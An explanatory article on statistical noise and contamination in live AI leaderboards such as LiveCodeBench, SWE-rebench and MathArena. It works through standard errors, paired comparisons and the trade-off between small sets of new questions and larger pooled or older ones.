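# Small samples of new questions and statistical noise in live AI leaderboards

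## Live leaderboards and the sources of noise in their scores

A benchmark for AI models is a set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and a leaderboard ranks models by their scores. Most of these models are large language models, programs that learn to produce text from enormous collections of it, much of which comes from the public internet. Researchers usually publish their benchmarks there too, so test questions and their answers can end up in the training data of later models, a problem called contamination. A contaminated model can score well by recalling answers, and nobody can tell recall from skill by the score alone.

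Live benchmarks are one way to test models on problems they are unlikely to have memorised. Their maintainers keep adding or replacing questions so that some were first published after the models' training ended. But only so many olympiad problems, programming contests and usable bug reports appear in a month, so a score that excludes older questions often rests on a few dozen new ones. That makes the score a rough estimate of what the model can do, and rankings based on such scores are imprecise too.

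Leaderboard maintainers can accept small sets of new questions, pool several months of questions, or keep the sets small and publish the uncertainty. A team may do more than one of these. The case for each option depends on how large the noise is and where it comes from.

### How a live benchmark works

LiveCodeBench, a test of programming ability, is a simple first example. In *LiveCodeBench*, Jain, Han and colleagues (2025) collect problems, or items, from the programming contest websites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces, and date each item by its contest. They score a new model only on items dated after its cutoff date, when its training data ends. If the developer has not published a cutoff, they use the model's release date. The range of dates that counts towards a score is the window. A model solves an item if its program passes all the hidden tests. Its score is the share of items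 it solves, and the leaderboard ranks models by score.

Comparing two models this way requires a window that starts after both training cutoffs, so the later cutoff determines how many problems are available. The paper's collection holds 612 problems from May 2023 to August 2024, about 38 a month. A model whose training data ended in June 2024 would leave two months, or about 76 problems at the average pace. Jain and colleagues put the two-month figure for LeetCode alone at about 40. They use these narrow windows to look for contamination, but when comparing models they average over several months and platforms to get a larger sample.

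A release is one dated version of a live benchmark's item set, and a run is one complete attempt by a model at that set. A model's answers can differ between runs because language models generate text partly at random.

### Five leaderboards

*LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) covers much more than programming, with 18 tasks in six categories: mathematics, coding, reasoning, language, instruction following and data analysis. Some tasks draw on recent material such as competition problems, news articles, film synopses and public datasets. Others are harder versions of older tests, or puzzles that a program generates. Every question has an objectively correct answer, so no human or AI judge has to grade it. The plan was to replace a sixth of the questions each month, which would refresh the whole set in about six months, and to wait a month before publishing new questions.

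The first LiveBench update added 90 questions and brought the total to 1,000, so the original set had about 910. The second update replaced 132 questions. White and colleagues count only these two updates in a version of their paper that includes results for a model dated 20 November 2024.

*SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) tests software engineering with items from open-source projects on GitHub. Each item pairs an issue, such as a user's bug report, with the code change that resolved it. The model works as an agent, issuing commands, reading the results and editing files to fix the problem. It succeeds if the tests that failed before now pass and the others still do. All models use the same simple agent program and prompts, so none gains an advantage from a better program. Each model gets five runs because an agent may recover from a mistake in one run but not in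 another.

The first SWE-rebench set had 294 tasks, and the later monthly sets were far smaller. The SWE-rebench (2026) leaderboard page lists monthly entries from August 2025 to February 2026, with 47 tasks in November and 57 in February. According to AI-Radar's news report *SWE-rebench Leaderboard*, the maintainers then moved to larger batches, starting with 110 tasks from March, April and part of May 2026. The downloadable version, Nebius' *SWE-rebench leaderboard*, held 860 tasks when Andriushchenko (2026) published it on 25 June. It still sorts them by month.

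Microsoft's SWE-bench-Live uses the same kind of item. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) describes an initial set of 1,319 tasks, drawn from issues opened between January 2024 and April 2025, and a plan for monthly updates. The project's website recorded 1,565 tasks in June 2025 (SWE-bench-Live, 2025). In September, the maintainers wrote on their GitHub page that they would add 50 checked issues each month (SWE-bench-Live, 2025).

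Zhang and colleagues built SWE-bench-Live's Lite subset by sampling 50 issues from each of the six months from October 2024 to March 2025, for a total of 300. The maintainers have since frozen the subset to keep comparisons fair and costs down, and the website's leaderboard uses it. The leaderboard therefore ranks models on aging issues even as the full dataset grows. According to a later note on the GitHub page, Claude 4.5, which has a knowledge cutoff of July 2025, might have seen the correct answers.

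*MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tests models on mathematics competitions soon after they take place, so each release is one competition. The two olympiads have 6 problems each, three other contests have 30 each, and the largest has 40. *MathArena* also includes recent problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming puzzles with no fixed schedule, bringing the total to 162 problems in seven sets. Each model answers every problem four times. Software marks the final-answer problems, and human experts grade the proofs.

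| Benchmark | Source of items | Promised rhythm | Actual rhythm | Items per release | Runs per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | Programming contests | Continuous, no fixed interval | 612 items over 16 months | About 40 LeetCode problems per two-month window | 10 |
| LiveBench | Recent texts, datasets and contests; generated puzzles | Monthly, one sixth replaced | Two updates by late 2024 | About 910 at first, then 1,000 | Unconfirmed |
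| SWE-rebench | GitHub issues and their fixes | Continuous | Monthly to February 2026, then a larger batch | 294 at first; 47 and 57 in two monthly windows; then 110 | 5 |
| SWE-bench-Live | GitHub issues and their fixes | Monthly | Updates in June and September 2025; ranking subset frozen | 1,319 at first; 50 a month planned from September 2025; 300 in Lite | Unconfirmed |
| MathArena | Mathematics competitions | As competitions take place | Seven sets in 2025 | 6 to 40 | 4 |

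### Two kinds of noise in one score

Suppose a model solves 30 of 50 new problems, a score of 60%. This score could have been different for two reasons. The contest organisers might have set 50 other equally suitable problems that were easier or harder for the model, which is item-sampling noise. Or the model might have solved 28 or 33 of the same 50 problems on another run, which is run-to-run noise.

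The two can be separated exactly. Let *u* stand for a model's solve rate on one item, the share of runs in which it would solve that item if it tried forever. Easy items have a *u* near 1 and hopeless ones a *u* near 0. Let *p* be the average of *u* over the whole population of items that the benchmark could have used. For a score that averages *K* independent runs on each of *n* independently drawn items, the variance (the square of the typical error) is

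variance of score = (variance of *u* between items) / *n* + (average of *u*(1 − *u*)) / (*nK*)

The first term is item-sampling noise, which depends on how much the items vary in difficulty for this model and not on *K*. The second is run-to-run noise, since *u*(1 − *u*) is the variance of a single right-or-wrong mark on an item with solve rate *u*. Adding items shrinks both terms, but adding runs shrinks only the second, so rerunning a model a thousand times on the same 50 items does not reduce the item-sampling noise.

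With a single run the formula gets simpler. The variance of *u* is the average of *u*² minus *p*², and the average of *u*(1 − *u*) is *p* minus the average of *u*². Added together they give *p* − *p*², whatever the mix of easy and hard items. The standard error of a single-run score, the typical distance between the score and the value it estimates, is therefore

standard error = √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

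It is largest at *p* = 0.5. The table below gives it there in percentage points, with the half-width of a 95% confidence interval, which is 1.96 times as large. (A 95% confidence interval is a range from a method that would catch the true value in 95% of repetitions. This simple version gets less reliable as samples get smaller.)

| Items | Standard error, one run | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.1 | ± 17.9 |
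| 50 | 7.1 | ± 13.9 |
| 110 | 4.8 | ± 9.3 |
| 500 | 2.2 | ± 4.4 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | ± 3.1 |

The 30-item row fits a typical MathArena competition, and the 50-item row fits a month of SWE-rebench. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so halving it takes four times as many. The last row slightly understates LiveBench's error, since the overall score is the average of six category scores, each based on only a fraction of the thousand questions. One of the two coding tasks has 78 questions, which gives a standard error of 5.7 points on that task.

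These numbers are large compared with the gaps between models on real leaderboards. In the February 2026 window of SWE-rebench, the first-place model scored 65.3% and the tenth-place model scored 60.0%. The window had 57 tasks, so each task was worth about 1.75 points and the gap between first and tenth was three tasks.

How much repeated runs help depends on how much of the variance comes from item sampling and how much from randomness between runs. If a model had a 50% chance of solving every item, there would be no item-sampling noise, and five runs on 50 items would cut the standard error from 7.1 points to 3.2. If it always solved half the items and always failed the other half, five runs would leave the standard error at 7.1. With the variance split evenly between the two sources, five runs would cut the standard error to 5.5 points and unlimited runs would cut it to 5.0, the same as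 a single run on 100 items.

### Comparing two models on the same items

A ranking compares models, so the error on the gap between two models matters more than the error on either score. If the models were tested on different questions, the variances of their scores would add, and the standard error of the gap would be √2 (about 1.4) times that of one score. For two models scoring near 50% on 50 questions each, the standard error of the gap would be 10 percentage points.

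On most live leaderboards, both models answer the same questions, so their results can be compared question by question, which is called a paired comparison. A batch of hard questions lowers both scores, and much of its effect cancels in the difference between them.

For single runs the calculation is short. On each item, write +1 if only model A solves it, −1 if only model B does, and 0 if they agree. The average of these numbers is the gap *d* between the two scores. Their squares are 1 wherever the models disagree and 0 elsewhere, so the average square is *q*, the disagreement rate: the share of items that exactly one of the two models solves. Variance is the average square minus the squared average, which gives

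variance of the difference per item = *q* − *d*²

standard error of the gap = √( (*q* − *d*²) / *n* )

Suppose model A solves 30 of 50 items and model B solves 27, with 8 solved only by A and 5 only by B. Then *q*, the share of items on which they differ, is 13/50, or 0.26, and *d*, the difference between their scores, is 0.06. The paired standard error is 7.2 points, compared with 9.9 if the two scores are treated as unrelated. The 6-point gap is still smaller than its own standard error, so these results give little reason to rank A above B. Nearly all the evidence about which model is better comes from the 8 to 5 split on the 13 items where their results differ.

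When two models are compared on the same items over repeated runs, the item-sampling term depends on how much the *difference* between their solve rates varies from item to item, and the run-to-run term is the sum of both models' randomness. If the models have the same solve rate on each item, the item-sampling term vanishes, leaving only randomness in the answers, which more runs can average away. Pairing and averaging therefore work well together, provided that the models have similar solve rates on each item.

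### How large each kind is in practice

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, examined whether real models are alike enough, using millions of item-level results and more than 100,000 pairs of models. Wang's terms "data noise" and "prediction noise" correspond to item-sampling noise and run-to-run noise here. For every pair of models on a benchmark, Wang computes the paired variance and splits it into these two parts wherever there are several answers per item. With few answers per item, the split needs a correction, because leftover randomness in the answers would otherwise be counted as a real difference between items.

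On most benchmarks, the total paired variance of two models with similar scores was close to *p*(1 − *p*), the variance of one model's single-run score. When both models score near 50%, this means they disagree on about a quarter of the items, whereas two unrelated models would disagree on half. A reader can therefore estimate the paired standard error from only a model's score and the number of items. It is roughly the figure in the table above, without the extra factor of 1.4.

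To explain the pattern, Wang fits the solve rates with a U-shaped curve, the Beta(*p*, 1 − *p*) distribution, in which a model solves most items either nearly always or almost never. Under this distribution, the two terms in a single model's variance each equal *p*(1 − *p*)/2, which matches the even split in the earlier example.

The other main finding is that run-to-run noise was usually larger than item-sampling noise in paired comparisons. Wang's worked example uses typical pairs of models scoring near 50% on HumanEval, a programming benchmark with 164 items. With one run and no pairing, the standard error of the gap between two models is 6 points. Either pairing or averaging over many runs reduces it to 4 points, and doing both reduces it to between 1 and 2. With both, the smallest gap that would pass the usual 5% significance test falls from 11 points to between 2 and 4. Getting the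 same improvement from new items alone would take at least nine times as many items.

Results on two larger benchmarks agree. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Wang had about 1,000 answers per item, and the item-sampling part of the paired standard error was typically less than half the run-to-run part. At exactly half, four runs per item would cut the standard error of a gap by 37%. On SWE-bench Verified, 500 software tasks from the older static benchmark SWE-bench, Wang compared two training runs that started from the same model. An unpaired analysis could not distinguish them. With pairing, the gap was 1.7 standard errors, short of the conventional threshold of 1.96, and averaging over five successive stages of training raised it to 3.5. This is the most favourable case one could pick, since the two models were closely related, and the item-sampling part was only about a sixth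 of the run-to-run part. Rival models from different companies probably have less in common.

The balance between run-to-run noise and item-sampling noise also depends on temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. On CRUXEval, a test of reading code, Wang found that most of the noise came from run-to-run variation at a temperature of 0.8 and from item sampling at 0.2, while the total barely changed. Jain and colleagues sample their ten answers for LiveCodeBench at 0.2. If LiveCodeBench behaves like CRUXEval, those ten answers reduce the error by less than the HumanEval figures suggest.

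Wang reports other exceptions, including multiple-choice tests on which models score close to guessing. All the measurements come from tasks with right and wrong answers, and they do not account for clustered items, such as several issues from one software project. Wang also raises an objection to averaging itself. Given enough runs, a model that solves every item 61% of the time will beat one at 60% by a statistically significant margin, but statistical significance does not show that a gap that small matters.

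Paired standard errors are difficult to show on a leaderboard. Each one applies to a pair of models, and a ranking of 30 models contains 435 pairs, but the usual layout has room for only one error bar per model. The measured difference between two similar models may have little noise, while the difference between either of them and a third model has a lot, and a single bar per model cannot show both. Wang proposes that maintainers publish item-level results, ideally with several answers per item, so that anyone can compute the comparison they need.

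## The case for ranking on small sets of new questions

The standard errors in the previous section don't account for contamination. If a model has memorised the answers to a tenth of a benchmark, its score is too high on every run. Adding more questions of the same age does not reduce this bias, because the model has probably memorised a tenth of those too. The case for small sets of new questions is that anyone can estimate the noise and allow for it, while nobody outside the developer can see how much of a score comes from memory.

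Bias distorts a ranking only if it differs between models. If contamination adds 8 points to two models' scores, the gap between them stays the same. But models that have seen the same questions can still gain different amounts. Suppose two models would solve 40% and 60% of the questions unaided, and both have memorised the same randomly chosen fifth of them. Their scores rise to 52% and 68%, because the weaker model has memorised more answers that it could not have worked out. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 16, but the order is still correct.

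Exposure is often unequal, though. Companies train on different data and stop collecting it at different dates, so a question published in early 2024 may be too recent for one model's training data but two years older than another's cutoff. On a benchmark that never changes, the answers have usually had more time to get into the newer model's training data.

### Evidence from 2024 and 2025

The clearest early evidence comes from LiveCodeBench, for which Jain and colleagues plotted each model's score on LeetCode problems against the problems' dates. The scores of DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter coding model fell sharply on problems from after August 2023, and those of OpenAI's GPT-4o fell sharply on problems from after November 2023. Each date is close to the model's release or training cutoff. The base version of the DeepSeek model, which was not further trained to follow instructions, fell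 from about 60% on the May 2023 problems to about 0% on the September problems. With about 20 LeetCode problems a month, the standard error of a monthly score near 60% is about 11 points, so noise cannot explain a fall that large.

Harder LeetCode problems probably don't explain these drops, because they should have lowered every model's score at the same time. These models' scores fell at different dates, and those of GPT-4-Turbo and Mistral Large showed no significant change over the same months. Scores on AtCoder problems also stayed fairly steady for all models, which suggests that the developers had trained on LeetCode solutions and that AtCoder solutions did much less to raise scores.

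Other results in the paper are weaker. Codestral, a coding model from Mistral, scored 36.5% on problems up to January 2024 and 28.3% on later ones. If those scores cover the whole collection, and problems were added at the average rate of 38 a month, the fall is a little over two standard errors. Jain and colleagues tested more than 50 models, so a few falls of that size near a cutoff could be due to chance. A simple before-and-after comparison also cannot rule out that the later problems were harder.

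They also had to accept more noise to reduce bias. To compare DeepSeek's models fairly with the rest, they kept only the 349 of 511 programming problems published since September 2023. Dropping the other 162 makes the standard error about 21% larger, but that increase is small compared with the bias it removes, which is tens of points.

MathArena's test for contamination uses human contestants' scores to adjust for difficulty. Balunovic and colleagues compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. They matched the two years by human quantiles, so if a contestant at a given rank scored higher in 2024 than in 2025, a model's score should be higher by about the same amount. Many models did better on the 2024 edition than this predicts, often by 10 to 20 points, and QwQ-Preview-32B did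 better by about 40. The discrepancy was much smaller on the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT). Balunovic and colleagues attribute this to the HMMT being less well known and so less likely to appear in training data.

Each edition of the AIME has only 30 problems. If the variance in a single run comes equally from the choice of problems and from randomness in the answers, a model scoring near 50% over four runs has a standard error of about 10 points on the difference between two editions. An excess of 10 to 20 points is therefore only one or two standard errors for a single model. Many models show such an excess, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because they all answered the same 60 problems, and the 2024 set may just have suited language models better than it suited teenagers. QwQ-Preview's excess of 40 points is much harder to explain that way.

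Balunovic and colleagues use "contamination" to mean both training on the problems and using the scores to choose between versions of a model. The test can't be used to distinguish the two. New problems remove both advantages, but they are not always entirely new. A search with OpenAI's Deep Research tool found 8 of the AIME 2025 problems and one of the HMMT problems online in a similar form. Most were easy, and Balunovic and colleagues judge that they did not affect the overall results.

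For software engineering, Badertdinov and colleagues ran seven open models on SWE-bench Verified and on the SWE-rebench items from March and April 2025, using SWE-rebench's standard set-up for both. The published percentages are consistent with there being 105 of these newer items.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | New items | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.7% | 21.3% | 18.4 |
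| DeepSeek-V3-1226 | 35.2% | 21.9% | 13.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.1% | 11.2% | 6.9 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 16.0% | 12.2% | 3.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 11.3% | 9.3% | 2.0 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 8.8% | 5.3% | 3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 4.9% | 3.2% | 1.7 |

Every model did worse on the new items, and the older DeepSeek version went from 4.5 points behind the newer one to 0.6 ahead. If we again assume that the variance is split evenly, the standard error of that 5.1-point shift is about 3.5 points, so the reversal could easily be noise.

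The strongest models' scores fall by more than noise would explain, but contamination is only one possible cause. Human reviewers had checked the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, while SWE-rebench collects its tasks automatically. Badertdinov and colleagues warn that some of their tasks may be badly described or impossible to solve from the issue alone, which would lower every score. Harder tasks would also lower a score of 40% by more points than a score of 5%, as in the table. However, SWE-rebench excludes long fixes and tasks that a language model rates as difficult, and human review left flawed tasks in SWE-bench Verified. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) reports that OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed and found flawed tests in 59.4% of them.

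A comparison within SWE-rebench avoids the difference in curation. Badertdinov and colleagues scored 13 models on issues from January 2025 and on issues from March and April, and only GPT-4.1 declined noticeably, from 31.1% to 26.7%. DeepSeek-V3-0324, which came out in late March and whose training data might have included January's issues, scored 21.7% and then 21.3%. This suggests that a few months' difference in the age of the issues had little effect on these models' scores, but it is weak evidence that SWE-bench Verified is uncontaminated, because that benchmark had been public for much longer.

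### Measurements from 2026

The models in those comparisons are now old, and developers have changed how they report results on the older benchmarks. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), OpenAI has stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified results because of contamination concerns, and Anthropic removes items that show signs of memorisation before it reports headline figures.

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent attempt to hold difficulty constant. It disguises the code in SWE-bench Verified but leaves the tasks the same. The system rewords the issue, renames files and functions, changes the order of definitions and rewrites code near the bug without changing its behavior. It translates the agent's commands back into the original names and checks the fix with the original tests. If a model can really solve the problem, the disguise should make little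 difference.

The disguise lowered GPT-5.1's score from 44.6% to 36.2%, GPT-5.4-mini's from 46.8% to 35.6%, and DeepSeek-v4-Flash's from 72.8% to 66.8%. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite fell by 14.4 points, but Chen and colleagues tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. For ranking, the changes in the gaps between models matter most. DeepSeek's lead grew by 5.2 points over GPT-5.4-mini and by 2.4 over GPT-5.1, while GPT-5.4-mini went from 2.2 points ahead of GPT-5.1 to 0.6 behind. By the rule of thumb from the previous section, each of these shifts is uncertain by roughly two or three points.

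Renaming caused most of the drop, at 6.0 to 7.4 points when applied alone, and rewording the issue caused almost none. Part of the drop may therefore come from models no longer benefiting from their general familiarity with well-known projects such as Django, a toolkit for building websites. Models would still benefit from that familiarity on a new Django issue, so the drop may overstate the bias that new questions remove. It could also understate that bias, since a model may still remember the logic of a fix under different names.

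To check whether the disguise had just made the tasks harder, Chen and colleagues applied it to 110 SWE-rebench items newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 17.27% of them both with and without the disguise. But this control could have missed an effect of the same relative size as the one on SWE-bench Verified, where the disguise reduced GPT-5.4-mini's successes by about 24%. The same relative drop from 17.27% would be 4.1 points, and the standard error of a paired difference on 110 items at that success rate is about 3.6 points for single runs.

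*BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) instead removed the items that a model had probably seen. The program first tests whether the model can complete distinctive snippets from a project's code, as a sign that the project was in its training data. It then checks whether the fix was still in the project's code at the model's training cutoff. Of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, 174 counted as clean for models in the Claude 4 family and 149 for GPT-5. The top ten entries on the leaderboard as of October 2025 scored 4.1 to 8.3 points lower on the clean items, a relative drop of 5.2% to 11.8%.

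But the clean items are harder. Tasks that would take an engineer one to four hours make up 8.4% of the full set and 14.4% of the 174 clean items. Reweighting Wu and colleagues' results to the original mix of difficulties reduces the falls in score to between 1.2 and 5.3 points. The falls for the ten entries then differ by at most about 4 points, and sampling noise accounts for some of that.

Wu and colleagues also found that the relative fall shrank from 42.5% for models from 2023 to 5.2% for the best entry from 2025. They conclude that the benchmark still reflects real improvement despite contamination. Other old benchmarks may be in a worse state. Scores on the Java part of Multi-SWE-bench, a similar test in several programming languages, dropped by up to 55.9%.

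Several other tests from 2026 found little or no advantage on older material:

- *InteractBench* (2026), a set of interactive programming problems, includes a test of six model configurations, among them Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Average scores changed only gradually as the researchers excluded older years. Each set contained all the later ones, though, and that overlap would smooth out a sudden fall.
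- *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) found no visible decline on recent medical and dental exams.
- *FIRE-Bench* (2026), in which agents try to rediscover published research findings, showed no consistent advantage for tasks from before the cutoff once the researchers had grouped them by difficulty. With only 40 tasks the uncertainty is large. On easy tasks, an agent using o4-mini scored 64.6 before the cutoff and 42.1 after it, with a margin of 21.4 on the second figure.

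Contamination seems to depend heavily on the benchmark and the model. The 2026 measurements on SWE-bench Verified suggest differences of a few points between current models, far less than LiveCodeBench found for DeepSeek in 2023.

### When a small new set beats a large old one

Mean squared error puts noise and bias on the same scale. It is the average of the squared distance between an estimate and the true value, and it equals the bias squared plus the variance. Let *b* be the difference in contamination between two models on the old items: the points it adds to one model's score minus the points it adds to the other's. Let *v* be the paired variance per item from the previous section. If the new items are clean, the mean squared errors of the gap between the two models are

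new set: *v* / *n*<sub>f</sub>

old set: *b*² + *v* / *n*<sub>o</sub>

where *n*<sub>f</sub> and *n*<sub>o</sub> are the numbers of new (fresh) and old items. The new set is better when

*b*² > *v* (1/*n*<sub>f</sub> − 1/*n*<sub>o</sub>)

A variance of 0.2 is about right for two similar models that disagree on a fifth of the items. With 50 new items and 500 old ones, the right-hand side is then 0.2 × (0.02 − 0.002) = 0.0036, and its square root is 0.06. The new set therefore gives the better estimate if contamination has helped one model by at least 6 percentage points more than the other. Adding old items hardly changes this threshold, which rises only to 6.3 points with an unlimited number of them.

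| New items, against 500 old ones | Break-even, variance 0.2 | Break-even, variance 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 7.9 points | 5.6 points |
| 50 | 6.0 points | 4.2 points |
| 110 | 3.8 points | 2.7 points |
| 300 | 1.6 points | 1.2 points |

The right-hand column shows the results if repeated runs removed half of the variance. Repeated runs reduce the noise on both sets, which strengthens the case for the smaller one.

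The calculation assumes that items are independent, that the variance per item is the same in both sets, and that the new items are clean. If the new items are contaminated, as with the AIME 2025 problems that were already online, their own squared bias must be subtracted from the left-hand side. The hardest assumption to satisfy is that the two sets measure the same skill. If SWE-rebench's tasks come from different kinds of project, or more of them are impossible, the gap between two models may change for reasons unrelated to memorization.

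The case for new questions is very strong on the 2023 LeetCode problems, where the DeepSeek base model lost about 60 points while GPT-4-Turbo's score barely moved. That difference is far larger than any break-even in the table. The case is also easy to make for the AIME. Both editions have 30 problems, so using the new one doesn't reduce the sample size, and any difference in contamination is enough to justify it. MathArena has kept adopting new editions, and *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) lists the 2026 editions of both the AIME and HMMT.

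The case for new questions is less clear for current models on SWE-bench Verified. The largest shift between two models in Chen and colleagues' experiment was 5.2 points, and the largest difference among Wu and colleagues' ten entries was about 4 after reweighting. Both are below the 6-point break-even for 50 new items with single runs, but above the 3.8-point break-even for 110. On these estimates, one month of SWE-rebench at its early-2026 size would usually give a worse estimate of the gap between two models than SWE-bench Verified, despite the latter's contamination. A batch of 110 could give a better estimate for the pairs whose contamination differs most.

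A ranking needs only the order of two models, and mean squared error understates how well new questions can recover it. Suppose model B is truly 3 points better than model A, but contamination has raised A's score on the old set by 5 points more than B's. The old set then shows A ahead by 2 points on average, with a standard error of 2, and puts the models in the right order only 16% of the time. The 50 new items have a standard error of 6.3 points and get the order right 68% of the time, even though a 5-point bias is below the break-even for mean squared error. If contamination had favoured B instead, the old set would almost always be right. Averaged over both directions, the old set is right 58% of the time, less often than the new set.

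The new set has this advantage only when the two models are close in ability. If B is truly 10 points better, the old set ranks the models correctly at least 99% of the time, whichever one contamination favours, compared with 94% for the 50 new items. For the 3-point gap, increasing the new set from 50 to 110 items raises its chance of ranking them correctly only from 68% to 76%.

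## The case for pooling several releases

One month of SWE-rebench has about 50 tasks, and six months have about 300. If two similar models get different results on a fifth of the tasks, the standard error of the gap between their scores is 6.3 points with one month of tasks and 2.6 points with six. A true lead of 5 points is smaller than the one-month error but nearly twice the six-month error. Pooling reduces the error without anyone having to collect new tasks faster.

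Maintainers can pool questions by waiting until enough new ones accumulate or by reusing questions from earlier months. Waiting keeps the questions newer than the models but delays the results. Reusing questions gives results immediately, but newer models may have trained on some of the reused questions.

### Waiting for a larger batch

Jain and colleagues compare models on LiveCodeBench by pooling problems from multiple months and contest websites. With the 349 problems they kept for the comparison with DeepSeek's models, the standard error of a score is below 3 points, versus about 11 points for a single month of LeetCode problems.

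One model with a recent training cutoff shortens the pooled window for every model in the comparison. But developers usually stop collecting training data some months before they release a model, so if the stated cutoff is accurate, several months of clean problems may already exist on release day.

SWE-rebench has a stricter rule. Its maintainers mark a result as potentially contaminated if any of the tasks come from issues created before the model's release date, whatever its training cutoff. GPT-5.4's version name carries the date 5 March 2026, so under this rule all the February tasks are potentially contaminated for it. A month of clean tasks would be available only a month after a model's release, and a six-month pool only after six months.

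SWE-rebench lengthened that wait when it switched to larger batches of tasks in May 2026. According to AI-Radar, the aim is a more robust and representative evaluation, with a wider range of problems for each model. AI-Radar also says the team plans to keep adding models often and using larger batches.

The first batch has 110 tasks covering between two and three months, or 37 to 55 tasks a month. The earlier monthly sets were about the same size, so the larger sample seems to come from waiting longer rather than collecting faster. At the same disagreement rate as before, going from February's 57 tasks to 110 reduces the standard error of a gap from 5.9 points to 4.3.

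A bigger monthly set might also be possible, but it would take more work. In a talk at the AI Engineer Europe conference in 2026, Badertdinov called collection mostly a filtering problem, because GitHub has plenty of raw material. The team filters out common defects with language models, then picks 10% more tasks than it needs because some faults show up only when agents attempt the tasks. People then check the final set by hand. Checking may therefore limit the size of a release as much as the supply of bug reports does.

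Waiting also makes results less useful to readers, who mostly want to know about models they can use now. According to SWE-rebench's news log, GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting joined the leaderboard on 14 January 2026, and the maintainers retired it on 20 March, 65 days later. If they had waited for three months of new tasks before ranking it, they would have retired the model before they had a result.

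### Reusing older items

Reusing items avoids the delay, and the mean squared error from the previous section shows when it is worth the risk of contamination. Suppose a pool covers *W* months with *n* items each. The latest month is clean, and on the other months' items contamination gives one model an advantage of *b* over the other. The pooled gap then has a bias of *b*(*W* − 1)/*W* and a variance of *v*/(*Wn*), where *v* is again the paired variance per item. The latest month alone has no bias and a variance of *v*/*n*. The pool gives the better estimate when

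*b*² < (*v* / *n*) × *W* / (*W* − 1)

With 50 items a month and a variance of 0.2, a six-month pool is better as long as *b* is below 6.9 points. For longer windows the threshold falls towards 6.3 points, the standard error of the gap on a single month's items. Therefore, if contamination favours one model by less than the standard error of one clean month, adding any number of older months improves the estimate.

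On the evidence so far, pooling passes this test for current models on software tasks. Researchers measured differences in contamination of about 5 points at most on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks had been public for much longer than six months. Pooling would have failed on the 2023 LeetCode problems, where the differences were tens of points. The threshold also falls as the clean set grows. With 110 clean items it can be as low as 4.3 points, so a team that already publishes large batches has less to gain from old items.

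LiveBench plans to replace only a sixth of its questions at a time and reuse the rest. White and colleagues choose which tasks to replace mainly by age and by how well current models do on them. They withhold new questions for a month, which they say means a sixth of the questions behind the public leaderboard are always private.

The first two updates fell short of that. The first added 90 questions, which made up 9% of the enlarged set, and the second replaced 132, or 13%. If the maintainers keep to the one-month delay, the private share also drops to zero whenever more than a month passes between updates.

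Replacing some of the questions takes much less testing than replacing them all. White and colleagues limit the leaderboard to the best or most popular 40 to 50 models, usually with about two versions from each family. They estimate that each update requires testing at most 50 models on 200 questions, or 10,000 answers. A new set of 1,000 questions would require 50,000.

Removing the easiest tasks also makes better use of the remaining questions. Badertdinov points out that tasks every model solves reduce a benchmark's effective size, and the paired formula shows by how much. If two close models both always solve a fraction *f* of *n* items, those items add nothing to the difference between the models, and the comparison is about as informative as one on *n*(1 − *f*) items. A pool of 300 tasks in which both models always solve 100 is about as informative as a pool of 200. Since models keep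 improving, the older part of a pool tends to become less informative in this way even if nobody trains on it.

Replacing easy tasks with harder ones makes scores from different releases hard to compare, though, because an unchanged model can drop several points. A ranking avoids this problem only if every model on it has answered the same version of the set.

### Why a rolling ranking looks steady

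A rolling window always covers the latest *W* months. Each month, the newest items enter and the oldest leave. Let σ be the standard deviation of the difference between two models on one item, so that σ² is the variance *v* above. The window contains *Wn* items, and the standard error of the gap is

error = σ / √(*Wn*)

When the window moves forward by one month, *W* − 1 months of items stay in it. The gap changes only because one monthly average replaces another, and each of these has a weight of 1/*W*. Each monthly average has a standard error of σ/√*n*, and the difference between two independent averages has √2 times as much. The standard deviation of the change is therefore

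change = √2 × σ / (*W*√*n*)

Dividing the second by the first gives

change / error = √(2/*W*)

The table uses 50 items a month and a variance of 0.2.

| Months in the window | Standard error of the gap | Typical change after one month | Change / error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3 points | 8.9 points | 1.41 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 0.82 |
| 6 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 0.58 |
| 12 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 0.41 |

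In the table, the gap's error and its monthly change both fall as the window gets longer, but the change falls faster. With separate monthly sets, the gap moves by more than its error, so anyone who watches the leaderboard for a few months can see how noisy it is. With a six-month window, the gap moves by 1.5 points a month while its error is 2.6 points, so a reader who judged the error by the monthly movement would underestimate it by about 40%.

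Part of that steadiness comes from reusing items rather than from accuracy. A benchmark that published 300 completely new items for every release would also have an error of 2.6 points, but the gap between two models would typically move by 3.7 points from one release to the next, about 2.4 times as much as in the six-month rolling window. The rolling ranking looks more reliable only because five-sixths of its items are the same each time. The overlap also makes errors last, because if one month's tasks happen to suit a model, they keep raising its score until they leave the window half a year later.

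A fairer test of stability compares windows that are further apart. After *k* months, with *k* no greater than *W*, the ratio is √(2*k*/*W*). For a six-month window, it reaches 1 after three months and 1.41 after six, when the windows no longer share any items. Agreement between the rankings for January to June and July to December is much better evidence of stability than agreement between those for January to June and February to July.

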